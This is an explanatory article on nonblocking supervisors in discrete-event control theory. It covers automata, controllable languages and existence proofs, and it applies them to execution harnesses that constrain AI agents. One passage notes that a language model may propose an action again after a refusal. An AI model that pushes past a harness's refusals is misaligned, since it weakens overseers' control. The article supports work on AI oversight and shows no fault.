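# Nonblocking supervisors in discrete-event control, and their use for keeping AI agents recoverable

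## What is a discrete-event system, and what can a supervisor do to it?

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering for machines and processes that move in steps, such as a job starting, a part arriving or a motor failing. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham founded it at the University of Toronto in the early 1980s. An engineer models everything a system could do, specifies what it may do, and uses both to compute a *supervisor*, a rule that forbids certain steps at certain moments. The supervisor forbids as few steps as possible while keeping the system within its requirements. One common requirement is that the system can always finish its task or return to its starting position, and a supervisor that ensures this is *nonblocking*. The theory developed through work on factories and communication networks. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026)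 applies it to AI agents, programs in which a language model proposes actions such as deleting a file or releasing new software.

### Where the theory came from

By 1980 control engineers had a mature theory for systems described by differential equations, such as chemical plants and spacecraft, but nothing comparable for a production line or a database. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) recounts that people who worked on such systems relied on simulation and queueing models, and often designed the control logic by hand, using trial and error and some informal checking. Many did not clearly separate the controller from the thing it controlled. They lacked a way to compute a correct controller from a description of the problem.

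Ramadge and Wonham gave a first answer in a two-page conference paper, *Supervision of Discrete Event Processes* (1982), and Ramadge's doctoral thesis followed in 1983. Wonham and colleagues recall that computer scientists thought the mathematics trivial, that control engineers thought it impractical, and that one anonymous reviewer saw no place in control engineering for finite automata, the state diagrams on which the theory rests. Ramadge and Wonham's main paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, appeared in 1987, after a third journal accepted it, and a companion paper came out the same year. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), they surveyed the field for a wider engineering audience and listed intended uses including manufacturing, robotics, road traffic, logistics and computer networks. Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai, in *Marking Data-Informativity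 and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026), name autonomous driving and warehouse automation as typical applications today.

### Events, states and the automaton

A discrete-event system, as defined in the survey, is a dynamic system that changes when physical events occur abruptly, at intervals that may be irregular and unknown. An event is a labelled, instantaneous change of state, such as "packet received" or "machine breakdown". The state does not change between events.

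Whether something counts as a discrete-event system depends partly on how much detail one includes in describing it. *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) uses an office printer as an example. Its rollers and motors move continuously, but someone who wants ten pages printed thinks of the printer as idle, working or broken, with a few events that take it from one state to another.

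The basic theory also leaves out the times of events and keeps only their order. Ramadge and Wonham call this a logical model. Other models attach durations or probabilities to events, and calculating the average waiting time in a queue requires one of those. A logical model suits properties that should hold whatever the timing, such as that two vehicles never occupy the same section of track.

The standard way to write such a model down is an automaton, G = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, Q_m), with five parts:

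- Q is the set of states.
- Σ (sigma) is the finite set of events.
- δ (delta) is the transition function. For a state and an event it gives the next state. It is a partial function, which means that it has no value where the event cannot happen in that state.
- q₀ is the initial state.
- Q_m is the set of marked states, the ones that a designer singles out because the system should always be able to reach one of them.

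The survey's first example is a machine with three states, Idle, Working and Down, which begins in Idle. The event *start* takes it from Idle to Working. The event *finish* takes it from Working back to Idle, *breakdown* takes it from Working to Down, and *repair* takes it from Down to Idle. There are no other transitions, so the machine cannot break down while idle or go straight from Down to Working.

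Idle is the only marked state, since a return to Idle completes a work cycle. The machine can start again from Idle at once, because marking a state does not halt it. The designer chooses which states to mark. Cai's printer has nearly the same diagram, but Cai marks both the idle and the working state because the printer is in good order in either.

### Strings, prefixes and two languages

A run of the machine produces a sequence of events, and most of the theory is about these sequences. A *string* is a finite sequence of events, written here with dots, as in start·breakdown·repair. The empty string, ε, means that nothing has happened yet. A *prefix* of a string is any beginning of it, so start·breakdown·repair has four prefixes: ε, start, start·breakdown, and the whole string. A *language* is a set of strings.

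Every automaton G defines two languages. The generated language L(G) contains all strings that the system can produce from its initial state. The marked language L_m(G) contains the strings in L(G) that end in a marked state. The following examples show which of these languages some short strings belong to for the machine.

| String | State at the end | In L(G)? | In L_m(G)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Idle | yes | yes |
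| start | Working | yes | no |
| start·finish | Idle | yes | yes |
| start·breakdown | Down | yes | no |
| start·breakdown·repair | Idle | yes | yes |
| start·finish·start | Working | yes | no |
| start·start | none, the machine is already working | no | no |
| finish | none, the machine has not started | no | no |

Both languages are infinite. A string in L_m(G) consists of any number of complete cycles, each either start·finish or start·breakdown·repair. A string in L(G) consists of any number of complete cycles, possibly followed by an unfinished one, which is either start or start·breakdown.

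L(G) always contains every prefix of its strings, because a system cannot produce three events without first producing two. L_m(G) generally does not. For example, it contains start·finish but not start alone. G is nonblocking if every string in L(G) can be extended to a string in L_m(G).

A language can also describe behaviour that no finite automaton can capture. Suppose a buffer has no size limit and the only rule is that workers never take out more parts than they have put in. The rule is easy to state as a condition on strings, but an automaton for it needs a separate state for every possible number of parts in the buffer. Ramadge and Wonham therefore prove most of their general results for languages and use finite automata for computation.

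Engineers build larger models by combining small ones. In another example from the survey, two users share one resource, and each user cycles through the states Idle, Request and Use. If the users act independently, the joint system has nine states, one for each pair of user states, and each event changes the state of only one user. In one of the nine, both users are using the resource at once. The designer probably wants to rule this out, but the model still includes it because the *plant*, the control engineers' term for the system to be controlled, includes everything that could happen without a supervisor.

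### What a supervisor can forbid

To model control, Ramadge and Wonham split the events into two groups, Σ = Σ_c ∪ Σ_u. A supervisor can forbid the *controllable* events in Σ_c at any time, but not the *uncontrollable* events in Σ_u, such as a breakdown, a lost packet or an outside disturbance. For the machine, it is natural to treat start and repair as controllable, and finish and breakdown as uncontrollable. Uncontrollable events can be welcome, as finish is. Gu and Zhu class the results of an agent's tool calls and the decisions of humans as uncontrollable.

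Which events are controllable depends on the equipment. Cai describes a warehouse in which a robot moves between areas and traffic lights guard some of the routes. A move is controllable only where a light can stop it, so a step to the right is controllable on some routes and uncontrollable on others. Adding a light to an unguarded route would make the move there controllable without changing the robot.

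A supervisor is then a function S that assigns to each history s in L(G) a set S(s) of events that may come next. The one condition on it is that S(s) always includes all of Σ_u. (Cai and Liu and colleagues let the function list the forbidden events instead, which comes to the same thing.)

The function takes the whole history as input because the current state may not be enough to determine which events to allow. Cai gives the printer an extra event, *sell*, and asks for a policy under which the owner repairs the printer after its first breakdown and sells it after the second. The printer is in the same state, broken, both times. The supervisor has to forbid *sell* after the first breakdown and *repair* after the second, so it must count the breakdowns. In practice, a second automaton can keep this count. It runs alongside the plant and changes state with the plant's events, and its current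 state determines what the supervisor allows.

The plant running under its supervisor is the *closed loop*, S/G. Its generated language L(S/G) follows from two rules:

1. The empty string ε is in L(S/G).
2. If s is in L(S/G), then s followed by an event σ is in L(S/G) exactly when the plant can produce σ at that point, so that sσ is in L(G), and the supervisor allows it, so that σ is in S(s).

The marked language of the closed loop, L_m(S/G), contains the strings of L_m(G) that survive in L(S/G).

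Suppose a machine may be repaired after it breaks down but must never run again. The supervisor allows all four events until the first breakdown, and after that it forbids only start. The closed loop can produce any number of start·finish cycles, followed by at most one start·breakdown·repair. After the repair, the machine is in Idle and no further event can occur. The supervisor must still allow finish and breakdown, but neither can happen in Idle.

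Suppose the factory wants a machine that never breaks down. No supervisor can forbid a breakdown, so the only way to prevent one is to forbid the start event from the outset. The closed loop then contains only the empty string.

So a supervisor very often has to intervene before the event that does the damage. The survey gives the example of a small factory in which two such machines put parts into a buffer of limited size and a third takes them out. The buffer must not overflow, but intervening once it is full would be too late, because a machine already at work may finish at any moment, and finish is uncontrollable. The supervisor therefore in effect reserves a slot for each part before work on it begins. It tracks the number of empty slots minus the number of feeding machines at work, and forbids both feeding machines to start when the result is zero.

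### Forbidding without forcing

All these supervisors act only by disabling controllable events, and none can make an event happen. After a breakdown, the supervisor can allow repair and forbid every other controllable event, but it cannot make the repair happen, so in the logical model the machine may stay in Down indefinitely. According to Wonham and colleagues, the term "supervisor" was chosen to reflect this limit, because control engineers conventionally think of a "controller" as something that forces an action. They add that the theory can represent forcing where an application needs it, which later sections discuss.

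When the supervisor allows several events that the plant can produce, the theory does not specify which comes next. For example, a working machine may finish or break down. The cause might be wear, chance, an operator's habits or a scheduling program, but the analyst does not need to model it. The model also omits probabilities, so the same automaton describes a machine that fails every hour and one that fails once in a century.

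This is a strength when the requirement is that something must never happen. If no string in L(S/G) overflows the buffer, the buffer does not overflow, however lucky or careless the operators are. The proof relies only on the list of events possible in each state and on forbidden events not occurring. Preventing forbidden events takes some care with an AI agent because, as Gu and Zhu point out, a language model may propose the same action again after a refusal.

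The model does not specify which of the possible events will occur, which is a weakness when a requirement says that something should happen. For example, if start·breakdown·repair belongs to L(S/G), that means only that a repair can follow a breakdown, not that one will.

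## What does it mean for a supervisor to be nonblocking?

A supervisor is nonblocking if the plant running under it can always reach a marked state. The literature has two formal definitions of this property, one in terms of strings of events and the other in terms of states.

### The definition in two forms

The form about strings needs one more piece of notation. The *prefix closure* of a language K, written pfx(K), is the set of all prefixes of the strings in K. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, write the standard requirement on a supervisor S and a plant G as

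pfx(L_m(S/G)) = L(S/G).

One inclusion in this equation holds for every supervisor, because L(S/G) always includes the strings in L_m(S/G) and all their prefixes. A supervisor is nonblocking if the other inclusion also holds, meaning that every string in L(S/G) is a prefix of some string in L_m(S/G).

The definition in terms of states is easier to picture. A state is *coreachable* if some sequence of events leads from it to a marked state. S is nonblocking if every state that the closed loop can reach is coreachable within the closed loop. A closed-loop state combines the plant's state with whatever the supervisor remembers. For the printer whose owner repairs it after one breakdown and sells it after two, "broken for the first time" and "broken for the second time" are different closed-loop states.

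The two forms are equivalent, and the proof is short:

- Suppose the equation holds, and take any reachable state x of the closed loop. Some string s leads to x. By the equation, s has a continuation t such that st is in L_m(S/G). The events of t then trace a path from x to a marked state.
- Suppose every reachable state is coreachable, and take any string s in L(S/G). It leads to some state x, and a path from x to a marked state has some sequence of events t. Then st is in L_m(S/G), so s is a prefix of a marked string.

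The first half of the proof relies on each string leading to exactly one state, which is true of the automata here because δ is a function. If a string could lead to either of two states, only one of which can reach a marked state, the equation might hold even though the system could get stuck.

The path to a marked state must exist within the closed loop, not just in the plant. Suppose a supervisor always forbids repair in the machine with the states Idle, Working and Down, of which only Idle is marked. The plant has a path from Down to Idle but the closed loop has none, so the supervisor is blocking even though the plant is nonblocking.

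### Deadlock and livelock

A closed loop can block in two ways. In a *deadlock*, it is in an unmarked state where no event can occur. Suppose two jobs share tools A and B. Job 1 picks up A first and job 2 picks up B first. Each then needs the other tool as well, and puts both back when it finishes. The automaton has four states, and only Free is marked:

- In Free, *take A* leads to A-held, and *take B* leads to B-held.
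- In A-held, *finish 1* leads back to Free, but *take B* leads to Both-held.
- In B-held, *finish 2* leads back to Free, but *take A* leads to Both-held.
- In Both-held, no event can occur, because each job is waiting for the tool that the other one has.

Here the plant itself is blocking, and a supervisor can fix this by forbidding *take B* in A-held and *take A* in B-held. The closed loop then never reaches Both-held.

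A state with no possible events does not make a supervisor blocking if the state is marked. The machine that must never run again after a repair ends up in Idle with no possible events, but its supervisor is nonblocking because Idle is marked.

In a *livelock*, events go on for ever among states from which no marked state is reachable. Suppose a cleaning robot starts at its dock, the only marked state:

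- From Dock, *leave* leads to Hall.
- From Hall, *return* leads to Dock, and *enter* leads through a one-way door to Room 1.
- From Room 1, *cross* leads to Room 2, and from Room 2, *cross back* leads to Room 1.

The robot can always make another move, so it never deadlocks. But once it has gone through the one-way door, it can only go back and forth between the two rooms. A supervisor that forbids *enter* is nonblocking.

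A system can block in only two ways. If a state is not coreachable, every event possible there leads to a state that is also not coreachable, since otherwise the first state would have a route to a marked state. A system that enters such a state can therefore never reach a marked state, and it either halts or runs indefinitely.

Some of the literature uses "deadlock" more broadly. In *A practical approach for maximally permissive liveness-enforcing supervision*, Nazeem and Reveliotis study systems in which jobs compete for limited resources, as in automated production or guided-vehicle traffic. They call it a deadlock when some jobs are waiting for one another in a circle, even if other jobs continue. Suppose a third job, with its own tool, joins the two in the example. It can keep starting and finishing forever while the other two are stuck, so by the definitions above the whole system is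 in a livelock. A test for whether some event is always possible would miss the problem. Nazeem and Reveliotis catch it by marking only the state with no jobs in the system, which can't be reached while the two jobs are stuck.

### Why safety is not enough

A safety requirement rules out bad behaviour, such as a buffer overflowing or two vehicles colliding. If every string of a closed loop meets the requirement, forbidding more events cannot violate it, because doing so only removes strings. The safest supervisor therefore always forbids every controllable event. Its closed loop has the fewest strings, so it meets any safety requirement that some supervisor can meet.

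In the machine example, this supervisor forbids start, so the machine stays in Idle forever. That is useless but not blocking, because Idle is marked. Now suppose customers start the machine by pressing a button, so that start is uncontrollable and repair is the only event the supervisor can forbid. A supervisor that forbids every event it can will now forbid repair. If a customer presses the button and the machine breaks down, it stays in Down, a deadlock that the plant did not have without the supervisor.

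Less extreme supervisors can have the same fault. In an example from Ramadge and Wonham, a cat and a mouse move around a maze of five rooms, numbered 0 to 4, through doors that are each for either the cat or the mouse. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's, which connects rooms 1 and 3. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. They must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to where they started, so the starting position is the only marked state.

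A supervisor that enforces only the first requirement may let the cat go from room 2 to room 0 and then the mouse from room 4 to room 3. The animals are still apart, but the mouse's only way out leads to room 0, where the cat is. The cat can go to room 3, where the mouse is, or to room 1, and the door that nobody can close leads from there to room 3. To keep the animals apart, the supervisor has to close all three doors, so neither animal can ever move again.

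Ramadge and Wonham's nonblocking supervisor avoids this by shutting the mouse in room 4 as soon as the cat leaves room 2. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in room 2 and lets the mouse use rooms 0, 3 and 4, from which it can get back.

Majumdar and Schmuck describe a related way for a supervisor to meet its requirements and still be useless. In systems that run for ever, a requirement often depends on an assumption about the plant. For example, a depot might have to dispatch every parcel, on the assumption that lorries keep arriving. A supervisor could satisfy this requirement by keeping the gate shut, because the requirement doesn't apply if lorries stop arriving. Supervisory control theory excludes such supervisors by requiring that every finite string the closed loop can produce has an infinite continuation on which the assumption holds. Majumdar and Schmuck treat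 this condition as the counterpart of the ordinary nonblocking requirement for systems that complete tasks.

### The requirement as a formula

Computer scientists who verify programs have their own notation for requirements of this kind. In computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about a system's possible futures, the nonblocking requirement is

AG EF marked.

A means "on all runs", E means "on some run", G means "at every point", and F means "at some point". The formula therefore means that at every point of every run, some continuation reaches a marked state. If it holds for the closed loop, every reachable state is coreachable, which is the state form of the definition. *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020) gives the special case in which the initial state is the only target, so it is always possible to return to it.

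The logic normally requires every run to continue forever, but a closed-loop system may stop. The usual remedy is to add a self-loop to each state that has no outgoing events. This does not affect whether the formula holds, because a self-loop makes no new states reachable.

The E in the formula is essential because it makes the formula express what can happen. Liveness, as *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) defines it, guarantees that the system will keep returning. Tripakis (2019), in *Temporal logic, CTL*, gives "it is possible to recover from any fault" as an example of a property that no single run can settle, since a run may stay in a faulty state for ever even though a way out was open the whole time. Linear temporal logic, the other common notation, describes runs one at a time and cannot express AG EF marked, as the computer scientist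 Mike Gordon proves in lecture slides using two models.

### What the choice of marked states decides

The designer's choice of marked states can reverse what a supervisor has to do. Suppose a program clears old files from a disk. Its three states are Home, with all files in place; Staged, with the old files in a trash folder; and Done, with the trash emptied. The event *stage* leads from Home to Staged, *restore* leads from Staged back to Home, and *purge* leads from Staged to Done. No event can occur in Done. The supervisor can forbid any of the three.

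| Marked states | What nonblocking requires | What this means for *purge* |
|---|---|---|
| Home, Staged and Done | nothing | the supervisor may allow or forbid it |
| Done only | the clean-up can always be completed | the supervisor must keep it possible |
| Home only | the files can always go back | the supervisor must forbid it |
| Home and Done | the files can go back, or the clean-up is complete or can be completed | the supervisor may allow or forbid it |

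If the designer marks every state, L_m(S/G) and L(S/G) are the same language, so every supervisor is nonblocking, even one that leaves the program stuck in Staged.

If the final state Done is the only marked state, a supervisor is nonblocking when the task can always be completed. A supervisor that never allowed *purge* would be blocking, because the program could never finish. To be nonblocking, the supervisor must therefore keep this irreversible step available.

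If only Home is marked, nonblocking means that the program can always return to Home. Nothing leads out of Done, so the supervisor has to forbid *purge*, and the program can only move files into the trash folder and back.

Marking both Home, as a proper resting place, and Done, as a proper ending, does not prevent the program from deleting the files for good. The closed loop is nonblocking as long as *some* marked state stays reachable. A supervisor that forbids nothing meets this requirement, because Home and Done are themselves marked and the program can go from Staged to either. In general, marking an additional state can only make the requirement easier to meet. If the system can never leave that state, the supervisor may still let it go there and lose the ability to reach any other state.

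A designer could instead impose two separate requirements, AG EF Home and AG EF Done. No supervisor can meet both in this example, because the program needs *purge* to reach Done and cannot return to Home afterward. A later section discusses which states to mark for an AI agent, whose actions may include deletions like this one.

### Home states and reversibility

Petri net researchers have long studied the case in which return is always possible. A Petri net is a model in which tokens sit in places and each event removes tokens from some places and adds them to others. The net's state is the distribution of tokens. In *Reversible Computation in Petri Nets* (2021), a home state is one that is reachable from every reachable state, and a net is reversible if its initial state is a home state. *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* (2023) uses the more general notion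 of a home space, which is a set of states such that, from every reachable state, the system can reach at least one state in the set. A supervisor is thus nonblocking exactly when the marked states form a home space of the closed loop.

A home state is one that the system can reach from anywhere, even if it didn't start there. In the clean-up program without a supervisor, Done is a home state, but the state named Home is not. Reaching a home state counts as a return only if the system has been there before, which is why reversibility is defined in terms of the initial state. *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* also points out that a net can have a home state without being reversible. For example, a machine that workers unpack once and then run in cycles can always return to Idle but never to its box.

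*Semiflows, Home Spaces, and Home States* (2025) proves that if the initial state is a home state, every other reachable state is one too. From any reachable state x there is a path to the initial state, and from there a path to any other reachable state y. This holds even if there are infinitely many states. If a supervisor is nonblocking with only the initial state marked, the closed loop can therefore always reach every state that it could reach from the initial state. *Home Spaces and Invariants to Analyze Parameterized Petri Nets* (2024) adds that a system whose initial state is a home state has no sink, meaning a state with no successor.

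How much a system restores by returning to a state depends on what the model counts as part of that state. *Reversible Computation in Petri Nets* studies nets whose events can also run backwards, where a full state includes a history of past events as well as the positions of the tokens. It defines a home state in two ways: the stricter definition requires both the history and the token positions to match, while the more flexible one requires only the positions to match. A system can therefore be reversible by the flexible definition and still keep a record of its past events.

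The idea carries over to Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses actions and chance determines the next state. A home state is one that the agent has some chance of reaching, if it chooses suitable actions, from every state it can get into. If we ignore the probabilities and keep only which steps are possible, this becomes the condition for automata again.

Feng, Cai and Wonham (2009), in *A structural approach to the nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, treat deadlock freedom, liveness and reversibility in manufacturing systems as cases of the nonblocking property. For a given closed loop, a suitable choice of marked states gives each of them:

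- For reversibility, mark only the initial state.
- For deadlock freedom, in the strict sense that some event is always possible, mark every state in which an event can occur. A reachable state without events is then unmarked and has no path to a marked state.
- For liveness, in the sense usual for Petri nets that every event can always occur again at some later point, take the events one at a time. For each, mark the states in which it can occur, and check that the closed loop is nonblocking.

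A reversible system is also live in this sense for every event that can occur at all, because it can return to its initial state and repeat the steps that led to that event.

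## Why is there a single least restrictive nonblocking supervisor?

A designer usually starts from a *specification*, a language E ⊆ L_m(G) that contains the acceptable ways for the plant to complete its task. A suitable supervisor is nonblocking and keeps L_m(S/G) within E. Many such supervisors may exist, and some may forbid far more than others. If any exist, one of them is *maximally permissive*, meaning it allows everything that any other suitable supervisor allows. The reason depends on which languages a supervisor can achieve.

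### Controllable languages

A language K is *controllable* if uncontrollable events cannot lead out of its set of prefixes. Take any prefix s of a string in K, and any uncontrollable event u that the plant can produce after s. Then su must also be a prefix of a string in K. In symbols, the condition is

pfx(K)Σ_u ∩ L(G) ⊆ pfx(K),

where pfx(K)Σ_u is the set of all strings that consist of a prefix from K followed by one uncontrollable event.

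The theory also needs a condition on marked states. K is *closed relative to L_m(G)* if

K = pfx(K) ∩ L_m(G).

This means that if a prefix of a string in K ends in a marked state, the prefix is itself in K. The condition is necessary because a supervisor cannot unmark a state. If the plant passes through a marked state on its way to a later one, it has completed a task at the earlier state too.

The machine with the states Idle, Working and Down shows how the conditions differ. Only Idle is marked, and finish and breakdown are uncontrollable.

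| K | Controllable? | Closed relative to L_m(G)? | Supervisor that achieves K |
|---|---|---|---|
| {ε} | yes | yes | always forbids start |
| {ε, start·finish} | no, a breakdown can follow start | yes | none |
| {ε, start·finish, start·breakdown·repair} | yes | yes | forbids start after one cycle |
| {start·finish, start·breakdown·repair} | yes | no, it leaves out ε | none |

The third and fourth languages have the same prefixes, but the third means "at most one cycle" and the fourth means "exactly one cycle". A supervisor can't enforce the fourth, because it can't make the machine start, and the machine already counts as finished in its initial state. A designer who wants exactly one cycle has to unmark the model's initial state.

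Many specifications are automatically closed. If the requirement is only that certain things never happen, the acceptable strings form a language A that contains every prefix of its strings, and E is A ∩ L_m(G). Every prefix of a string in E is in A, so any such prefix that ends in a marked state is also in E.

### The existence theorem

In 1987 Ramadge and Wonham proved that the two conditions are exactly what a nonblocking supervisor needs:

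*Let K be a nonempty language with K ⊆ L_m(G). There is a nonblocking supervisor S with L_m(S/G) = K if and only if K is controllable and closed relative to L_m(G).*

To prove that the conditions are necessary, suppose that S is such a supervisor. Because it is nonblocking, L(S/G) = pfx(K).

- Take a string s in pfx(K) and an uncontrollable event u that the plant can produce after s. The closed loop can produce s, and S has to allow u, so the closed loop can also produce su. Hence su is in pfx(K), and K is controllable.
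- The strings in L_m(S/G) are those in L(S/G) that end in a marked state of the plant. Hence K = L(S/G) ∩ L_m(G) = pfx(K) ∩ L_m(G), and K is closed relative to L_m(G).

For the other direction, suppose that K meets both conditions. Let S allow, after each history s, all uncontrollable events and exactly those controllable events σ for which sσ is in pfx(K). The main step is to show that L(S/G) = pfx(K), which follows by induction on the length of strings:

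1. The empty string is in both languages, since K is not empty.
2. Suppose that s is in both, and that the closed loop can produce σ next. If σ is controllable, sσ is in pfx(K) because S allows σ only in that case. If σ is uncontrollable, sσ is in pfx(K) because K is controllable.
3. Conversely, suppose that sσ is in pfx(K). The plant can produce sσ, since K ⊆ L_m(G), and S allows σ after s. So the closed loop can produce sσ.

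It follows that L_m(S/G) = pfx(K) ∩ L_m(G), which equals K because K is closed relative to L_m(G). The prefixes of L_m(S/G) are therefore exactly the strings in L(S/G), so S is nonblocking.

The second half of the proof also shows how to build the supervisor. It runs an automaton for K alongside the plant and forbids every controllable event that K does not allow next.

Ramadge and Wonham give a simpler version for supervisors that may block. For a nonempty K, a supervisor can achieve L(S/G) = K exactly when K is controllable and contains all its own prefixes. The language produced by the blocking supervisor that always forbids repair meets this weaker condition.

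### Why a largest controllable language exists

If K₁ and K₂ are controllable, so is their union. Take a prefix s of a string in K₁ ∪ K₂, and an uncontrollable event u that the plant can produce after s. Then s is a prefix of a string in one of the two languages, say K₁. Since K₁ is controllable, su is also a prefix of a string in K₁, and therefore of a string in the union.

The same argument works for any number of languages, even infinitely many, because each step uses only one of them. It also works for closure relative to L_m(G). Any prefix of a string in the union is a prefix of a string in one of the languages. If that prefix ends in a marked state, that language contains it, and so does the union.

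At least one controllable language lies within the specification E, because the empty language has no prefixes and so meets the condition trivially. The union of all the controllable languages within E is also controllable, lies within E and includes each of them. This union is the *supremal controllable sublanguage* of E, written E↑ here.

If E is closed relative to L_m(G), so is E↑. To see this, add to E↑ all its prefixes that end in marked states. The enlarged language has the same prefixes as before, so it is still controllable, and it still lies within E because E is closed. But E↑ was already the largest such language, so it must have contained these prefixes from the start. (If E is not closed, the designer can instead take the union of all the languages within E that meet both conditions.)

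Together with the existence theorem, this gives the main result. If E↑ is not empty, some nonblocking supervisor achieves it. Any other suitable supervisor achieves a controllable language within E, so that language is part of E↑. If E↑ is empty, there is no suitable supervisor. Ramadge and Wonham thus reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists, in their main 1987 paper, to finding the largest controllable language within a given legal one.

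Strictly speaking, only the closed loop is unique. Two maximally permissive supervisors can differ on whether to allow events that the plant could not produce anyway, such as *repair* while the machine is idle.

Suppose that the machine may break down at most once. E contains all strings of complete cycles with no more than one breakdown. It is not controllable, because the machine may start again after a breakdown and a repair, and the supervisor cannot then prevent a second breakdown. No controllable language within E can therefore include a start after the first repair. Removing all strings with such a start leaves a controllable language. The supervisor that achieves it is the earlier one for a machine that must never run again after a repair, although here the designer specified only the limit of one breakdown.

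### The same argument for supervisors

One can also combine two suitable supervisors, S₁ and S₂, directly into a supervisor S that allows an event whenever S₁ or S₂ allows it.

Without a precaution, combining two suitable supervisors can produce an unsuitable one. Suppose that a robot can open a cabinet and then take what is inside, that taking it is unacceptable, and that all states are marked. S₁ always forbids *open* and always allows *take*, which does no harm because the cabinet stays shut. S₂ always allows *open* and always forbids *take*. Each is suitable alone, but S allows both events, so the robot can open the cabinet and take what is inside.

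The problem arises because S₁ allows *take* after *open*, a history that cannot occur under S₁. To fix this, we change each supervisor to forbid all controllable events after any history that its own closed loop cannot produce. This changes neither closed loop. In the example, S₁ now forbids *take* after *open*, and so does S.

After this change, the closed loop under S produces exactly the strings that S₁/G or S₂/G can produce. Suppose it has produced such a string s and the next event is σ. If σ is controllable, one of the two supervisors allows it. That supervisor's closed loop can produce s, since otherwise the supervisor would forbid σ, so that closed loop can also produce sσ. If σ is uncontrollable, any closed loop that can produce s can also produce sσ. S therefore stays within the specification.

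S is also nonblocking. Take any string s that the closed loop under S can produce, and suppose S₁/G can produce it too. Since S₁ is nonblocking, it allows every event on some path from the state s reaches to a marked state. S allows all those events too, so the closed loop can follow the same path.

The cat and the mouse from the previous section illustrate such a combination. One supervisor could always keep the cat in room 2 and let the mouse use rooms 0, 3 and 4. Another could always keep the mouse in room 4 and let the cat use the rest of the maze. If we combine the two, either animal may leave first, but after that only the same animal may ever go out, because the other supervisor's closed loop does not include any history in which that animal has left. Other suitable supervisors let the animals take turns. Combining all suitable supervisors gives the one that Ramadge and Wonham found,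 which lets either animal go out whenever the other is at home.

Allowing only what both supervisors allow, however, can cause blocking. Suppose a robot goes from its dock, the only marked state, to a storeroom, and can return through an east door or a west door. One supervisor keeps the east door shut and another keeps the west door shut. Each is nonblocking, but with both in force, the robot can't return to the dock. Ramadge and Wonham show that two nonblocking supervisors can operate together without blocking only if their marked languages are *nonconflicting*, meaning that any prefix the two languages share is also a prefix of some string they share. Here, both languages contain strings that begin with the robot leaving the dock, but they have no such string in common.

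The doors also show that a *most* restrictive nonblocking supervisor need not exist. If the robot must be able to leave the dock, the supervisor only needs to let it return through one of the two doors, and neither choice is more restrictive than the other.

### When no supervisor exists

The supremal controllable sublanguage can be empty even for a very small plant. Suppose a depot receives an order (u), dispatches a parcel (c), receives a second order, dispatches a second parcel, and then stops. The only complete run is u·c·u·c. The depot cannot refuse orders, so u is uncontrollable, but the supervisor can forbid c.

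The marked strings are u·c and u·c·u·c, after which no order is outstanding. The depot has only one parcel, so the specification is E = {u·c}.

The first order can arrive whatever the supervisor does. The supervisor then has two options:

- If it forbids c, the depot is in a deadlock with an order outstanding.
- If it allows c, the depot dispatches its parcel and reaches a marked state. But a second order can now arrive. If the supervisor allows c again, the depot completes u·c·u·c, which is not in E. If it forbids c, the depot is in a deadlock.

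E is closed relative to L_m(G) but not controllable, because u can follow u·c in G, but u·c·u is not a prefix of any string in E. E's only proper sublanguage is the empty language, so E↑ is empty.

The supervisor could meet either requirement alone. If blocking were acceptable, it could forbid c from the start, and the depot would never complete an unacceptable string. If the depot had a second parcel, so that u·c·u·c was acceptable too, the supervisor could allow everything. The depot could also solve the problem by being able to stop taking orders after the first parcel, which would make the second order controllable.

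So if the result is empty, no supervisor can meet the specification without blocking. The designer has to change something else, such as the specification, the choice of marked states or the equipment.

### Why other requirements may have no best supervisor

The result depends on the kind of requirement. Suppose a plant can produce two events, *wait* and *g*, in any order, a supervisor can forbid either, and *g* must happen infinitely often. A supervisor that forbids a second *wait* in a row meets the requirement, and so does one that allows two in a row, or three, or a thousand, before forbidding the next.

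None of these is maximally permissive, because the next one always allows more. No other supervisor, finite-state or not, is maximally permissive either. Any supervisor that meets the requirement has a largest number n of waits that it allows before the first g, since otherwise the plant could wait forever. A supervisor that allows n + 1 waits before the first g, and then requires g at every step, also meets the requirement and allows something that the first supervisor forbids.

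If we combine all the suitable supervisors, as in the argument for the nonblocking case, the combined supervisor allows any number of waits. So it lets the plant wait forever, which none of the individual supervisors allows.

The argument fails only when we combine infinitely many supervisors. Suppose we combine two, and consider an infinite run under the combination. Each finite beginning of the run is possible under at least one of the two, so one of them allows infinitely many of these beginnings. That supervisor must then allow the whole run, so g happens infinitely often. With infinitely many supervisors, each beginning may need a different one, and there may be none that allows the whole run.

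*On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar, 2019) expresses this in terms of topology. It shows that the infinite runs a supervisor allows always form a closed set, meaning that if the supervisor allows every finite beginning of a run, it allows the whole run. A union of infinitely many closed sets may not be closed, though a finite union always is. Because requirements on infinite runs do not always have a maximally permissive solution, Schmuck and colleagues aim to compute some suitable supervisor whenever one exists.

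The nonblocking requirement avoids this difficulty because it concerns only finite strings. Each must have a finite continuation to a marked state, which a single supervisor can allow. If g leads to a marked state in the example, the maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor forbids nothing, because g is always possible. This supervisor also lets the plant wait forever, a weakness that a later section discusses.

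A designer who wants g to happen and wants a unique best supervisor can set a deadline, but has to choose its length. If at least one of every ten consecutive events must be g, for example, any violation shows up in a finite string, so the earlier argument applies. The maximally permissive supervisor allows nine waits in a row and then forbids *wait*.

Ramadge and Wonham warned that an optimal solution is far from guaranteed in supervisory control. They note that there may be none when the theory is extended to include communication delays or simultaneous events. There may also be none when the supervisor does not observe every event, as a later section explains.

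### Why engineers want maximal permissiveness

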